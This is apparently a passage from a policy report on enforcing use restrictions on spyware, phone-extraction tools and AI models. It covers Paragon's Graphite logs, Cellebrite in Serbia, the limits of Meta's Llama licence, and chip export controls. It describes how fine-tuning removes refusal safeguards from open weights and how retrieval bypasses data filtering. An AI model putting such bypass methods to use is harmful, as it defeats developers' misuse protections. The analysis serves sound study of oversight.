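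This measure was based more directly on misuse by NSO's customers than any other taken against the company. The government could act on its own investigation, without a victim who had access to a court or a platform willing to reveal its detection methods. It punished the vendor rather than the agencies that had misused the product, which gave other spyware companies a reason to care about whom they supplied, even if enforcing their contracts had never been worthwhile.

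The listing hurt NSO but did not put it out of business. In October 2025 an American investment group took control of the company after investing "tens of millions of dollars", according to SiliconANGLE's *US investor consortium buys controlling stake in spyware developer NSO Group* (2025). The new owners appointed David Friedman, a former US ambassador to Israel, as chairman. They planned to get NSO off the list, which would make it easier to buy American equipment and sell to US agencies, according to Globes' *NSO appoints ex-US Ambassador David Friedman as chair*. NSO says Israel's defence ministry will continue to supervise it, according to heise online's *US investors take over spyware manufacturer NSO Group*.

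The US government's position may change. NSO has argued that the WhatsApp injunction would prevent the government from using its products, according to CyberScoop, although the government still had the company on a blacklist at the time. The Straits Times described NSO as blacklisted in June 2026. Blacklisting is an executive decision, so a later administration can reverse it without finding that NSO's customers behave better. The injunction is harder to remove because NSO must persuade a court, but it protects WhatsApp's systems and does not address whom governments may legitimately target.

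## Paragon and Cellebrite: logs kept by the customer and licences stopped after misuse

NSO says its customers must hand over their logs when it investigates a complaint, but its investigations are private. In 2025 an Italian parliamentary committee searched the logs of a similar product, Graphite, which the Israeli company Paragon Solutions sells to governments. That year Cellebrite, another Israeli company, stopped some customers in Serbia from using its tools for copying the contents of seized phones. Customers ran both products on their own premises, and neither vendor acted until outsiders had found signs of misuse.

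### How WhatsApp's notices exposed Graphite

Graphite, like Pegasus, reads messages on the phone itself. *Relazione sull'utilizzo dello spyware «Graphite» da parte dei servizi di informazione* (2025), by COPASIR, the Italian parliament's intelligence oversight committee, describes how operators installed it. An operator added the target to a WhatsApp group and sent a PDF file. The phone automatically generated a preview of the file, which installed the spyware without the owner touching anything. WhatsApp fixed the flaw on 17 December 2024.

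On 31 January 2025 WhatsApp warned users that it believed Paragon's customers had targeted them. CPJ's *Italian investigative journalist Francesco Cancellato targeted with Paragon spyware* (2025) gives the number as about 90 worldwide. Seven had Italian phone numbers. Cancellato, who edits the news site Fanpage, said publicly that evening that he had been warned. Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia, who work for Mediterranea Saving Humans, a charity that rescues migrants at sea, also said they had been warned.

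Italy's domestic intelligence agency, AISI, and its foreign intelligence agency, AISE, both had Graphite licences. Their contracts forbade using it against journalists or human rights activists. Witnesses told the committee that the licence did not cover turning on a phone's microphone or camera, or copying its photo gallery. Paragon also barred its customers from targeting the phones of certain countries, but Italy was not one of them, so a foreign agency could have attacked Cancellato's phone without breaking that rule.

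### What the logs recorded, and who could read them

Every operator had to log in with a username and password. The system then kept two records of what the operator did, both on the agency's premises. The committee compared these records with the paperwork for each operation, while forensic experts looked for traces on the phones.

| Record | What it contains | Who can delete it | Who has examined it |
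|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition database, at the agency | Material taken from targets' phones | The agency | COPASIR |
| Audit register, at the agency | Operations and every log-in, including Paragon's maintenance visits | Not the agency, according to COPASIR | COPASIR |
| Authorisations, at the intelligence department and the Rome prosecutor general's office | Requests and approvals for surveillance | Not stated | COPASIR |
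| Traces on the phone | Signs of infection, often incomplete | The spyware may erase them, or the phone may overwrite them | Citizen Lab and the prosecutors' experts |

Paragon told the committee that it could not see whom its customers targeted or what they collected. It could enter the system for maintenance, but the register recorded each visit. A ban on targeting journalists therefore depended on the agencies' own staff.

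On 7 May 2025 committee members visited both agencies and searched the two records for Cancellato's number, but found nothing. They also found no request to monitor him in the authorisation files, and concluded that the Italian services had not used Graphite on him.

An empty search is weaker evidence than that conclusion suggests. The agencies could delete entries from the database, and more than three months had passed since WhatsApp's notices. The register was supposed to be safe from deletion, but the committee describes no test of this. Osservatorio Nessuno's *Italy's intelligence oversight committee COPASIR report on Graphite spyware raises more questions* (2025) asked whether the committee was just trusting the program's graphical interface. The interface displays whatever the server returns, and the agency ran the server. A search by phone number would also miss an operation filed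 under a different identifier, such as an email address.

The committee contradicts itself about deletion, stating in one passage that the agency can delete captured data itself and in another that agencies cannot delete such data without the provider's help. The second passage may refer only to the audit register, but the committee does not say so. It mentions the problem because Italian law requires the services to destroy intercepted material after an operation, keeping only the authorisations. An auditor would want that material preserved. A register that recorded who was targeted, when and by which operator, but no messages, could give auditors a record while still allowing the agency to comply with the law.

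The records did show surveillance of Casarini and Caccia. The committee found that the government had properly authorised it, and accepted that it did not break the contract, because the agencies had targeted the two men over possible links to irregular immigration and not as human rights activists. Access Now's *No normalising spyware* (2025) objected that the committee had not clarified the legal basis for treating the men's activities as a threat to national security. The committee's dates are also hard to reconcile, since it says the operation ended in May 2024 but Graphite was approved for it in September.

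The contract terms published by the oversight committee do not specify who decides whether a suspect also counts as an "activist". The customer decided, and the committee agreed with its decision. An accurate log could prove that the agencies had spied on Casarini, but it could not show whether the contract allowed it.

### The inspection that Italy refused

Paragon and Italy disagree about who ended the contracts. On 6 February 2025 newspapers reported that Paragon had cut Italy off. The government told parliament on 12 February that nobody had cancelled a contract. According to the committee, Paragon and the agencies agreed on 14 February to stop using Graphite on new targets until the inquiry was over, and the decision to end the contracts came later.

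Paragon gave a different account on 9 June, four days after the committee's report reached parliament. It said it had offered both the government and parliament a way to find out whether anyone had used its system against Cancellato, and had ended the contracts because they declined, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *What is the Paragon case and what is happening*. Reuters' *Italy and Israeli Paragon part ways after spyware affair* reported that the conflicting accounts drew widespread criticism from Italy's opposition parties. The dates are consistent with both sides telling the truth, since they could have suspended use in February and then each cancelled for its own reasons.

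Italy's intelligence department admitted refusing the offer. It called a Paragon inspection of the logs "invasive" and "unverifiable in scope, results and method", according to The Record's *Spyware maker cuts ties with Italy after government refused audit*. Government sources told Decode39 that giving a foreign private company access would have damaged the agencies' reputation with their foreign counterparts.

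This objection is serious because the register covered all the agencies' Graphite operations, including counter-espionage and counter-terrorism. Few governments would reveal whom they were watching to a foreign company whose founders include a former commander of Israel's Unit 8200. But the objection applies only to inspection by Paragon. According to Citizen Lab's *Graphite Caught*, COPASIR said it had considered Paragon's method and its own search equivalent. They were not quite equivalent, because Paragon's engineers would know where a deleted entry might leave a trace and members of parliament would not. An Italian expert with a security clearance could have done the search using Paragon's technical instructions, without showing Paragon the results.

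The sanction had fairly little effect on Italy, because AISI's contract was due to expire on 7 November 2025 anyway and WhatsApp had already closed the route into phones that exposed the operation. Paragon lost a customer, but it could now point to a public case of enforcing its terms. LaPresse's *Spyware case Paragon for questions about journalist surveillance ask Italy* (2025) quotes the company as saying that it acted after "suspected misuse" beyond the contract's conditions, and that questions about the journalists should go to the Italian government.

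### Three infections in one night

On 12 June 2025 Citizen Lab published evidence that a Graphite customer had targeted a second Fanpage journalist, Ciro Pellegrino, through Apple's iMessage. The same iMessage account was also used to attack a prominent European journalist who asked to stay anonymous. Spyware companies normally give each customer separate servers and accounts, so the researchers concluded that one customer had targeted both.

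In March 2026, experts working for prosecutors in Rome and Naples reported on the phones of seven people, including Cancellato, Pellegrino, Casarini and Caccia. Cronache della Campania's *Paragon case* (2026) describes the experts as police specialists and university professors of computer forensics. They found traces of spyware on the phones of Cancellato, Casarini and Caccia, all dating from the early hours of 14 December 2024, and thought the three attacks might belong to one campaign. They found no traces on Pellegrino's phone, although Citizen Lab had.

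The prosecutors also ordered an inspection of the Graphite server that AISI used, which found operations against Casarini and Caccia but none against Cancellato. This matched the result of the parliamentary committee's search, although Blueprint for Free Speech's *Italian hacking scandal exposes the myth of 'ethical spyware'* had called the committee's inquiry "clearly flawed". Either another customer attacked Cancellato on the same night, which would be a remarkable coincidence, or the server's records were incomplete, which would mean someone had got round a register that the agency supposedly could not edit. The public evidence does not settle which is right.

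Paragon may be able to help the prosecutors without seeing any Italian secrets. If it gives each customer separate servers and accounts, its own business records might show which customer used the iMessage account that attacked Pellegrino. But according to *Paragon is not collaborating with Italian authorities probing spyware attacks, report says*, the company had not answered the prosecutors' request for information by April 2026. A vendor that offers an audit to protect its reputation can later decline to give evidence, unless the contract or a court requires it to.

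Parliament's checks became weaker as the affair widened. IrpiMedia reported that Francesco Gaetano Caltagirone, one of Italy's richest men, had also received a WhatsApp notice. COPASIR followed up on further journalists and on well-known figures in finance, but its *Relazione sull'attività svolta dal 1° gennaio al 31 dicembre 2025* (2026) describes only answers from the government official responsible for the intelligence services, who confirmed that they had obeyed the law. It mentions no new search of the logs.

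The committee also wants to limit warnings like the ones that started the affair. It asked parliament and the government to consider rules that would stop messaging companies from revealing lawful surveillance, perhaps by having an official body check each warning before it is sent. The committee is right that a warning can ruin a legitimate investigation. But with such a check, a state body would have decided whether Cancellato learned of the attack, and without the warning nobody would have known to search for his number.

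### Phone extraction on a police force's own machines

Cellebrite's tools require physical access to a phone. An officer connects a seized phone by cable to a Cellebrite device or a computer running the company's software. If the phone is locked, the tool may exploit a flaw in the phone's software to get past the lock. It then copies the contents, such as messages, photographs and location history, and a second program sorts them for investigators. All of this can happen in a police laboratory with no internet connection.

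Cellebrite knows who bought a licence, and may learn more when a customer downloads an update or asks for help with a particular model of phone. It does not need to know whose phone the customer is searching, so, as with Graphite, it relies on the customer to follow any rule about legitimate targets.

Cellebrite can put pressure on a customer after delivery by refusing to renew a licence that has an expiry date, as Microsoft can with its offline speech programs, or by withholding updates. Without updates, the tool will still open every phone it could open before, but it becomes less useful as people buy new phones and install security fixes. If, for example, these changes each year put a quarter of the phones that police could still open out of reach, the tool would open 56 per cent as many after two years without updates.

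Cutting off a customer can be slow. Cellebrite announced in March 2021 that it would stop selling to Russia and Belarus, but the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported in October 2022 that Russian investigators were still using its products.

### Serbia, and the cases that followed

Amnesty International's December 2024 report on surveillance in Serbia, *A Digital Prison*, describes the case of Slaviša Milanov, a journalist whom police took to a station after a traffic stop in February 2024. He left his phone with them. Amnesty found that someone had used a Cellebrite tool to unlock it and had then installed NoviSpy, spyware that could take screenshots and switch on the microphone or camera. Serbian police rejected the findings.

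The misuse combined two products, and Cellebrite had made only the first. Its tool opened a phone in police custody, which is what the company sells it to do. The use was abusive because of the target and what happened next, so a record of the extraction alone might have looked like routine police work.

On 25 December, nine days after the report, police detained a student protester. Amnesty later found that they had used Cellebrite's tool to unlock his Android phone through previously unknown flaws in the software that handles USB connections, and had then tried to install another app. On 25 February 2025, Cellebrite announced that it had investigated Amnesty's December allegations and stopped the "relevant customers" from using its products. It did not name them or explain how it had stopped them. The announcement came ten weeks after the report, which is quick compared with a lawsuit,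 but police had misused the tool at least once more in that time.

Google fixed the flaws in Android, which protected phones that received the updates, whether or not the police unit examining them still had a valid licence. Owners of older phones that no longer get security updates had to rely on Cellebrite to stop the unit's licence.

In early 2026, Citizen Lab's researchers concluded that Jordanian authorities had used Cellebrite's tools on activists' phones, and that Kenyan authorities had used them on the phone of Boniface Mwangi, an activist and politician, after his arrest in July 2025. Cellebrite did not announce a suspension in either country. It told TechCrunch that the cases could not be compared with Serbia, and that the researchers' high confidence was not direct evidence.

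Cellebrite's caution is defensible in principle, since a forensic trace may not show whether a court approved the search. But Cellebrite can get that evidence more easily than the victims can. It could renew a licence only if the customer produces the extraction record and the court order for a disputed case. Without such a requirement, the company can ask researchers for proof that only its customer holds.

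### How far logs and withheld updates would work for AI

An AI model's log can hold much more than Graphite's register because it can include each request, any attached files and the answer. An independent inspector with the right to read the log could learn a lot about a user's purpose. But a defence department might still describe a search of phone locations as counter-espionage, just as Italy described its surveillance of Casarini as immigration control. The contract would therefore need to define forbidden uses by things an inspector can observe, such as the number of people in a search.

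The bigger difficulty is knowing when to inspect. Graphite left traces on phones and passed through WhatsApp, and in Serbia the police gave the phones back, so there was evidence that led to every inquiry described above. An analyst who runs purchased data through a model on a sealed network leaves no traces on anyone's phone, and no messaging company sees an attack. The people in the files would not know to complain. An audit right over AI would therefore have to include regular or random inspections, because inspections that depend on a complaint might never happen.

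Withholding updates would also put less pressure on an AI customer than on a customer for phone tools. Phone tools lose value as phones change, but a model that can match location records this year can still match them in five years, because the analyst supplies the new data. The model's knowledge of events becomes outdated, and the department has to maintain the machines and surrounding software, but none of that requires the vendor to release a new model.

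A vendor would have much less leverage over a customer whose surveillance programme already works well enough with the old model than over one that wants the newest capabilities, for example to find flaws in software before an opponent does. An expiry date built into the licence would affect both equally.

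## Meta's Llama: use restrictions on weights that anyone can download

Cellebrite can put pressure on a police force by withholding licences and updates. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses this leverage, because anyone who has downloaded the files can keep using them. Meta has published the weights of its Llama models since 2023, under terms that forbid military use. When researchers linked to the Chinese army turned a Llama model into a military chatbot, Meta could object but could not stop them.

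### What Llama's users agree to

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* requires users to obey the law, including trade law, and to follow the separate *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*. In the first part of that policy, users promise not to use Llama, or "allow others" to use it, for illegal acts such as terrorism and the exploitation of children.

Other bans cover activities that may be legal. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that the Llama 3 policy prohibits military applications but that enforcement "remains a challenge". Meta also forbids the use of Llama to operate critical infrastructure. Its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives the example of an electricity supplier, which may not use Llama to help manage a city's grid but may use it for unrelated work. Both jobs could run on the same server with the same copy of the model, so only the supplier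 would know which one it was doing.

A government agency or government partner that wants to use Llama for a forbidden purpose can email Meta, which considers such requests case by case. The ban on military use is therefore partly a requirement to ask permission first. A defence contractor with a legal department might well ask, but an army has no reason to do so if it expects a refusal.

Meta relies on its users to pass the terms along. Anyone who distributes a product built on Llama must include a copy of the licence and prominently display "Built with Llama". If a user breaks the terms, Meta can end the agreement, and the user must delete the model. But Meta says it cannot see what people type into downloaded models or what the models answer, so it would have to hear of the breach from someone else and then trust the user to delete the files.

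The policies for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4 withhold rights to the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from companies and individuals based in the European Union, whatever the intended use. Meta can check where a company is headquartered in public records, without seeing any of its requests to the model. However, a company based elsewhere may let staff in its EU offices work with the models.

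### The Chinese military chatbot

Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (1 November 2024) described academic papers by Chinese research institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army. Six researchers from three institutions, two of which were part of the army's research system, wrote one of the papers in June 2024. They took a Llama model with 13 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and trained it further on 100,000 records of military conversations to create a model called ChatBIT.

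According to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*, the paper did not specify exactly what the chatbot was for. The paper is evidence that military researchers built a prototype, but not that any unit used it. Meta replied that military use of Llama breaks its terms.

Meta's lack of control mattered less in this case than it might have, since an early 13-billion-parameter model gave the researchers little they could not have got elsewhere. It is more worrying that Meta found out because the researchers published their work and named the model, evidently with little concern about the threat of legal action by Meta. If they had kept the project secret, Meta would have had no logs, billing records or support requests to lead it to them.

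Meta had few useful responses. It could end the licence, but the researchers could ignore a demand to delete the model. It could sue, but foreign governments have broad immunity in American courts, and a Chinese court would be unlikely to enforce an American judgment against the army. Either way, Meta would first have had to show that the licence bound the researchers.

### Whether the licence would hold in court

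A copyright licence gives people permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal, such as copying a novel. The owner can attach conditions to that permission and sue anyone who copies without meeting them. If copyright doesn't protect a work, nobody needs permission to copy it, so the owner has much less power to enforce conditions.

Henderson and Lemley (2024) argued in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that model weights are largely procedures or methods, which copyright does not protect, rather than creative expression, which it does. Weights are in effect the procedure by which a model turns a request into an answer. A developer could reply that its engineers made creative choices when they selected the data and designed the training. But engineers generally make those choices to improve performance, a functional aim, and nobody picks the individual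 numbers. Henderson and Lemley treat the question as uncertain, so a developer that sued would be taking a risk.

Without copyright, a developer can still rely on contract law, since a person who clicks "accept" may have made a binding promise. But American courts disagree about whether to enforce promises not to copy material that copyright leaves free. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a man bought a database of telephone listings on CD and put them online, contrary to the terms in the box. The federal appeals court in Chicago enforced the terms, even though it assumed that copyright did not protect the listings. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the appeals court in New York threw out a claim that Google had copied song lyrics from a website whose terms forbade it, because federal copyright law displaced the claim.

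A court might be more likely to enforce a ban on military use than the ban in the lyrics case, because the military ban restricts what someone does with the model, not copying. Henderson and Lemley think terms against irresponsible use are easier to defend than terms that stop people from building competing models, though they doubt that either kind is enforceable.

Whether Meta has a copyright claim or only a contract claim matters most when one user passes the model to another. Suppose a student downloads Llama, accepts the terms and gives a copy to a friend in a military laboratory. If copyright protects the weights, the laboratory infringes when it copies them, whatever it knew about the terms. If Meta has only a contract, the student has breached it, but the laboratory is not bound because it never agreed to the terms. Henderson and Lemley write that terms of service bind "only the parties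 who actually deal with the AI company".

Meta offered the first Llama only to researchers it had approved, but within about a week, in March 2023, people were sharing the weights on file-sharing networks. Those who downloaded them there made no agreement with Meta.

| Legal claim | Whom the developer could sue | Main obstacle when the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Anyone who copies the weights without permission | A court may find that copyright does not protect weights |
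| Contract | Someone who accepted the terms | Later recipients made no promise, and some courts reject bans on copying unprotected material |
| Law against breaking software locks | Someone who breaks a lock | The developer published the files without one |
| Computer crime law | Someone who enters a computer without permission | Users run the model on their own machines |

The last row shows why WhatsApp did so much better against NSO, since a Llama user never needs to connect to Meta's servers after the download.

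Damages would be a poor remedy too, because Meta gives Llama away and rarely loses a sale when someone misuses it. A court could order a private user to stop, but Meta would have to discover any further breach itself. A court could not give the US government such an order.

Henderson and Lemley found in 2024 that no model developer had yet gone to court for damages or an order to enforce such terms, although some had suspended accounts on their own services. They doubted that cost explained this, because the developers include some of the world's largest companies. The licence for Stable Diffusion, a freely downloadable image generator, forbids using it to harass people, yet many users made sexual images of real people without their consent, and no developer sued them. The San Francisco City Attorney did sue the operators of websites that used altered open models in this way, under California's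 law on unfair business practices. That suit didn't depend on whether the operators had accepted any licence terms.

Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislators should decide which uses of AI to forbid. They see good reasons for courts to refuse to enforce private terms, which can deter honest research, suppress competition and give companies something like a copyright in material that nobody owns. Leaving the decision to legislators works well for the website operators in San Francisco but less well when the user is a state. A legislature may permit its army to analyse its own citizens' data, and a US law will not restrain researchers in Beijing.

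Legislators can also give a private licence the force of law. California's AI Transparency Act requires developers to build hidden markers into AI-generated content so that people can trace it, and to require their licensees to keep the feature working. A developer that learns a licensee has disabled the feature must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. This duty to stop comes from the statute, so it doesn't depend on whether copyright protects the weights. But it applies only after the developer learns that the feature has been disabled, which is difficult to discover once the weights have been downloaded.

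Klyman notes that few people enforce such licences for a living, but argues that most companies and individuals are not bad actors and may follow a clear policy anyway.

### How often software developers pass the terms on

Nobody can survey what people do with Llama on private machines, but researchers can check whether programmers who use a restricted model in public software keep its terms attached.

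In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) collected the listed licences of 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. They chose the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes" and searched GitHub, the main website for sharing program code, for Python programs containing those models' names. Because a name might appear only in a comment, they analysed the structure of each program to confirm that it ran the model. This left about 136,000 software projects using 6,999 models.

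The researchers compared the two licences in each pair of model and project. Licences written for AI models, such as Llama's, commonly require anyone who builds on the model to include the original terms, so that the use restrictions reach the next user. The researchers counted a violation if a project dropped terms it had to keep, and found violations in 128,568 of 362,424 pairs, or 35.5 per cent. Only 0.4 per cent of the links from models with AI-specific licences led to a project that still carried a licence of that kind. Most of the rest carried permissive licences, which let people use the software for almost anything if they credit its makers.

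The headline figure depends heavily on how one reads the AI licences. The violation rate was 1.1 per cent under a set of rules from an earlier study and 3.2 per cent under the European Union's licensing tool. Jewitt and colleagues say the gap arises because those rules, designed for ordinary software, do not account for restrictions on use. An AI-specific licence followed by a permissive one accounts for 85 per cent of the violations they found, and without this pattern the rate would fall to about 5 per cent.

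Some of these programmers have a reasonable defence. A program that uses a model often contains only the model's name and downloads the weights from Hugging Face when somebody runs it. The programmer has not copied the weights, and users can find the original licence on the model's page. Meta is stricter about Llama and requires a copy of the licence with any distributed product that is "built on or incorporates" the model. By that standard, many of the projects are in breach, but for omitting the licence rather than for using the model in a forbidden way.

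The conflicts in the study also seem to come more from carelessness than defiance, since Jewitt and colleagues calculated that the projects could resolve 86.4 per cent of them by choosing a different licence. The figures depend on programmers having labelled their licences correctly, and they exclude private software, where military work would be. Still, the military ban works by persuading honest people, and if programmers who publish their code rarely pass on the restrictions, the next user may never learn that it exists.

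Checking how people use the model is harder still. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) found that it had become much easier to track which licences people adopt, but that tools for tracking whether people obey the terms were "severely lacking". It describes three existing methods: scanning code automatically, reviewing it by hand and collecting reports from the community. Each needs code or behaviour that outsiders can see, so none would find a chatbot on a closed military network.

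### Safeguards inside the weights

A developer that can't monitor users can try to change what the model is able to do before releasing it. The encrypted memory that protects a licensed copy in a customer's data centre doesn't help, because anyone can read published weights.

Developers usually enforce use restrictions by training the model to refuse, but further training can undo this. The model may also have had little training to refuse some prohibited uses. According to Klyman, Meta said that its safety training for Llama 2 targeted criminal activity, hateful or harmful content and unqualified advice, such as medical advice. These categories cover much of the acceptable use policy, but not military use. Llama 2 would probably have summarised a field manual for a soldier who asked.

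A more durable approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this for biological weapons in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They automatically filtered material on dangerous biology out of the training text, then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

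They then attacked their own models by training them for up to 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted substantially, while earlier safeguards, which developers added after the main training, had generally failed within a few dozen steps. To reverse the filtering, an attacker has to teach the model a subject, which takes far more data and effort than teaching it to stop refusing.

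The protection failed when the researchers put the missing facts into the request, as a search tool would, because the filtered models could then use them. Anyone who runs downloaded weights can connect a search tool or load a collection of scientific papers, so filtering helps mainly with knowledge that is hard to find. The models in the study were also small. Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October 2026, has more than 100 times as many parameters, and a model of that size may be able to work out more of what its training left out.

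OpenAI took a related approach when it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It left some material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats out of the training data, and before the release its researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how they trained it on biology tasks with a web browser and on hacking exercises. The altered model still performed worse than o3, an OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" risk level in both fields.

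This kind of test is more useful than checking whether the model refuses, because it allows for an attacker removing the refusals. But OpenAI concluded that it could release the model because the model wasn't capable enough to be very dangerous. That argument becomes harder to make as open models improve. It also can't account for training methods that people invent after the release, when the developer can no longer take the weights back.

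Filtering would do little to prevent the uses that divided Anthropic and the Pentagon. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen is specific enough that a developer can remove it without making the model much worse at anything else. But an analyst who wants to match two files of phone locations needs a model that can compare tables, handle dates and write a short program, and accountants and hospital administrators need the same skills. Few people would want a model without those skills, and the analyst could still do the work with an ordinary database program.

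Military knowledge lies somewhere in between. Meta could filter field manuals and writing on tactics out of Llama's training data, but the ChatBIT researchers added 100,000 military conversations of their own. An army has more of this material than any AI company and good reason to add it.

### What Meta publishes now

Meta has not released all its models under the same terms. On 10 August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that people can run on their own computers. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) suggests it for private work such as document analysis and coding. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (2026) lists the licence as Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that does not limit what the model is used for and that the licensor cannot revoke at will. The licence therefore allows an army to build a chatbot on Muse Glimmer.

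Two months later, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a much larger model, with 816 billion parameters, designed for programming and for long tasks that it carries out by itself. Meta released it under a new Muse Model License, whose "limited commercial terms" let many developers use it for free. The announcement mentions no bans on particular uses, although the licence may contain some.

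| Model | Release | Weights | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 2025 | Public | Llama licence with an acceptable use policy |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Public | Apache 2.0, with no limits on purpose |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Public | Muse Model License, with commercial limits |
| Muse Wonder | 2026 | Kept by Meta | Proprietary |

Meta says that it gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because open weights carry their own risks, and that the model met the thresholds its safety framework sets for release. In the same announcement, it recommends software for training the model further. Developers need to be able to do this to adapt the model to their work, but it also lets someone remove the safety training.

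Hardware is not much of a barrier either. Meta says that two of Apple's desktop computers, each with 512 gigabytes of memory, can hold the whole model. A police unit or a small intelligence office could run it on its own premises, with no cloud company tracking its use. Customers can also rent access from firms such as Together AI and Fireworks AI, which run the model on their own machines. Those firms could watch for abuse and cut off an account, but a customer who objected could download the weights and keep using the model.

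Meta has kept its more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). It can still control who uses that model as long as it doesn't hand over the weights, but it gave up effective control over the use of its published models when it released them.

### When a model without limits is good enough

Llama also competes with models that have no use restrictions. A survey by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM, 2024) listed developers that had released models without an acceptable use policy, most of them under the Apache 2.0 licence. Mistral's Mixtral and xAI's Grok-1 were available on those terms by April 2024. Some developers described the intended use only in a model card, a document that accompanies the model, which Klyman notes is not an enforceable contract.

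Chinese developers' own use policies would not restrain the Chinese state. In 2024 Klyman found that Baidu and DeepSeek forbade users to generate content that endangered national security or subverted state power. In January 2025 DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, which allows any use. From then on, a Chinese military laboratory worried about breaking Meta's terms could have used a strong Chinese model without violating its licence. Meta describes Muse Spark Open as the most capable open-weight model from the US, which does not rule out stronger ones from other countries.

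A restriction therefore deprives a user only of the restricted model's advantage over the best unrestricted one, and adds the trouble of switching. The loss varies by task. For sorting phone records or summarising intercepted messages, an older open model may be good enough, so a vendor that refuses the work changes little except who supplies the software. For finding unknown flaws in well-defended computer systems, a few months' lead may decide whether the work succeeds, so a vendor that withholds its best model denies the user something valuable.

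A supplier's refusal can cause delay and expense even if it can't prevent the use. Defenders of open release therefore go too far when they infer, as they sometimes do, that restrictions are pointless because somebody else will always supply the model. Downloading the weights is free, but a defence department also needs machines, engineers, security approval and software that works with the new model. The Pentagon's slow removal of Claude shows how long a switch can take, even with several willing suppliers. Legislators or the press may take an interest during the delay.

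Meta's ban on military use is most likely to change the behaviour of companies that it could have bound by an ordinary contract. A defence contractor that takes licences seriously will avoid Llama or ask Meta for permission, and can switch to an Apache-licensed model if Meta refuses. A foreign army that doesn't care about the licence can use Llama anyway.

Unrestricted models also weaken other vendors' bargaining positions. If a vendor asks a US agency to accept a ban on mass surveillance, the agency can turn to the open models that NVIDIA and Palantir offer, and the better those models become, the less it needs to concede. The vendor's position is strongest at the start, while its model can do something that no published model can. Its restriction lasts only as long as that lead, unless a government controls something the customer cannot download, such as the chips.

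## Data centres in the Gulf: use restrictions written into US export licences

A vendor's ban loses force once a customer can download a comparable model, but the customer still needs chips to run it. Serving a strong model to a whole government takes thousands of advanced chips, most of which Nvidia designs, and the United States can require a licence to export them. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are building very large AI data centres with these chips. The US government had more power over these buyers than any AI vendor has had over the Pentagon, and it used that power mainly to keep the chips away from China.

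### How export law follows a chip after the sale

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of goods that have both civilian and military uses. Its rules still apply after a chip leaves the United States, covering later shipments between foreign countries and transfers to a new user in the same country. If a data centre in Dubai sold a server to a Chinese company in the same city, the sale could break US law even though no American took part.

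BIS considers who will receive the chips, who will use them and for what, and it can attach conditions to its approval. For example, a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register on sales of certain chips to China requires the recipient to screen its own customers so that banned parties cannot use the chips remotely. The rule also caps shipments to China at half the volume of the same product shipped to users in the United States, a condition that has more to do with protecting American supply than with what the buyer does.

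Exporters must keep records for five years, and BIS can send an officer to the buyer's premises to check that the goods are there and being used as approved. A foreign buyer that refuses this visit, called an end-use check, risks losing future licences.

Breaking the rules is a crime that can bring up to 20 years in prison, but American prosecutors may be unable to reach a foreign company. The more practical threat is the Entity List, the Commerce Department blacklist that includes the spyware maker NSO. BIS can list a company without proving that it broke a rule. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, under the bureau's May 2025 guidance, foreign companies that train models for Chinese clients could be listed "even where no export violation occurs" if those models could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

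BIS can act on a suspicion, without having to prove a breach as a vendor seeking damages in court would. It has less power over chips it has already allowed to be exported, because they keep working for years whatever it decides later.

### Who in the Gulf may have the chips

The first Gulf arrangement was largely private. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company whose past dealings with Chinese technology firms had worried US officials. The two companies signed an assurance agreement, developed in consultation with the US and UAE governments, that committed them to rules on trade, security and responsible AI. They did not publish the full text, so outsiders cannot tell what "responsible AI" required of G42 or its customers.

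The US and UAE governments took over in May 2025, when President Trump visited the Gulf and the UAE announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power. G42 and American partners are building the first large part, a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the preliminary 2025 agreement would have let the UAE import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips.

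In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips to G42 and to Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi government. The department made the approvals conditional on security and reporting requirements. US law keeps individual export licences confidential, so the public knows these conditions only in outline.

In July 2026, BIS replaced most of this case-by-case licensing for the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists approved recipients who need no licence for advanced AI chips.

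| Recipient | Licence needed for advanced AI chips? |
|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | No |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No, until 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries in the UAE | No |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | Yes, but BIS intends to review applications favourably |
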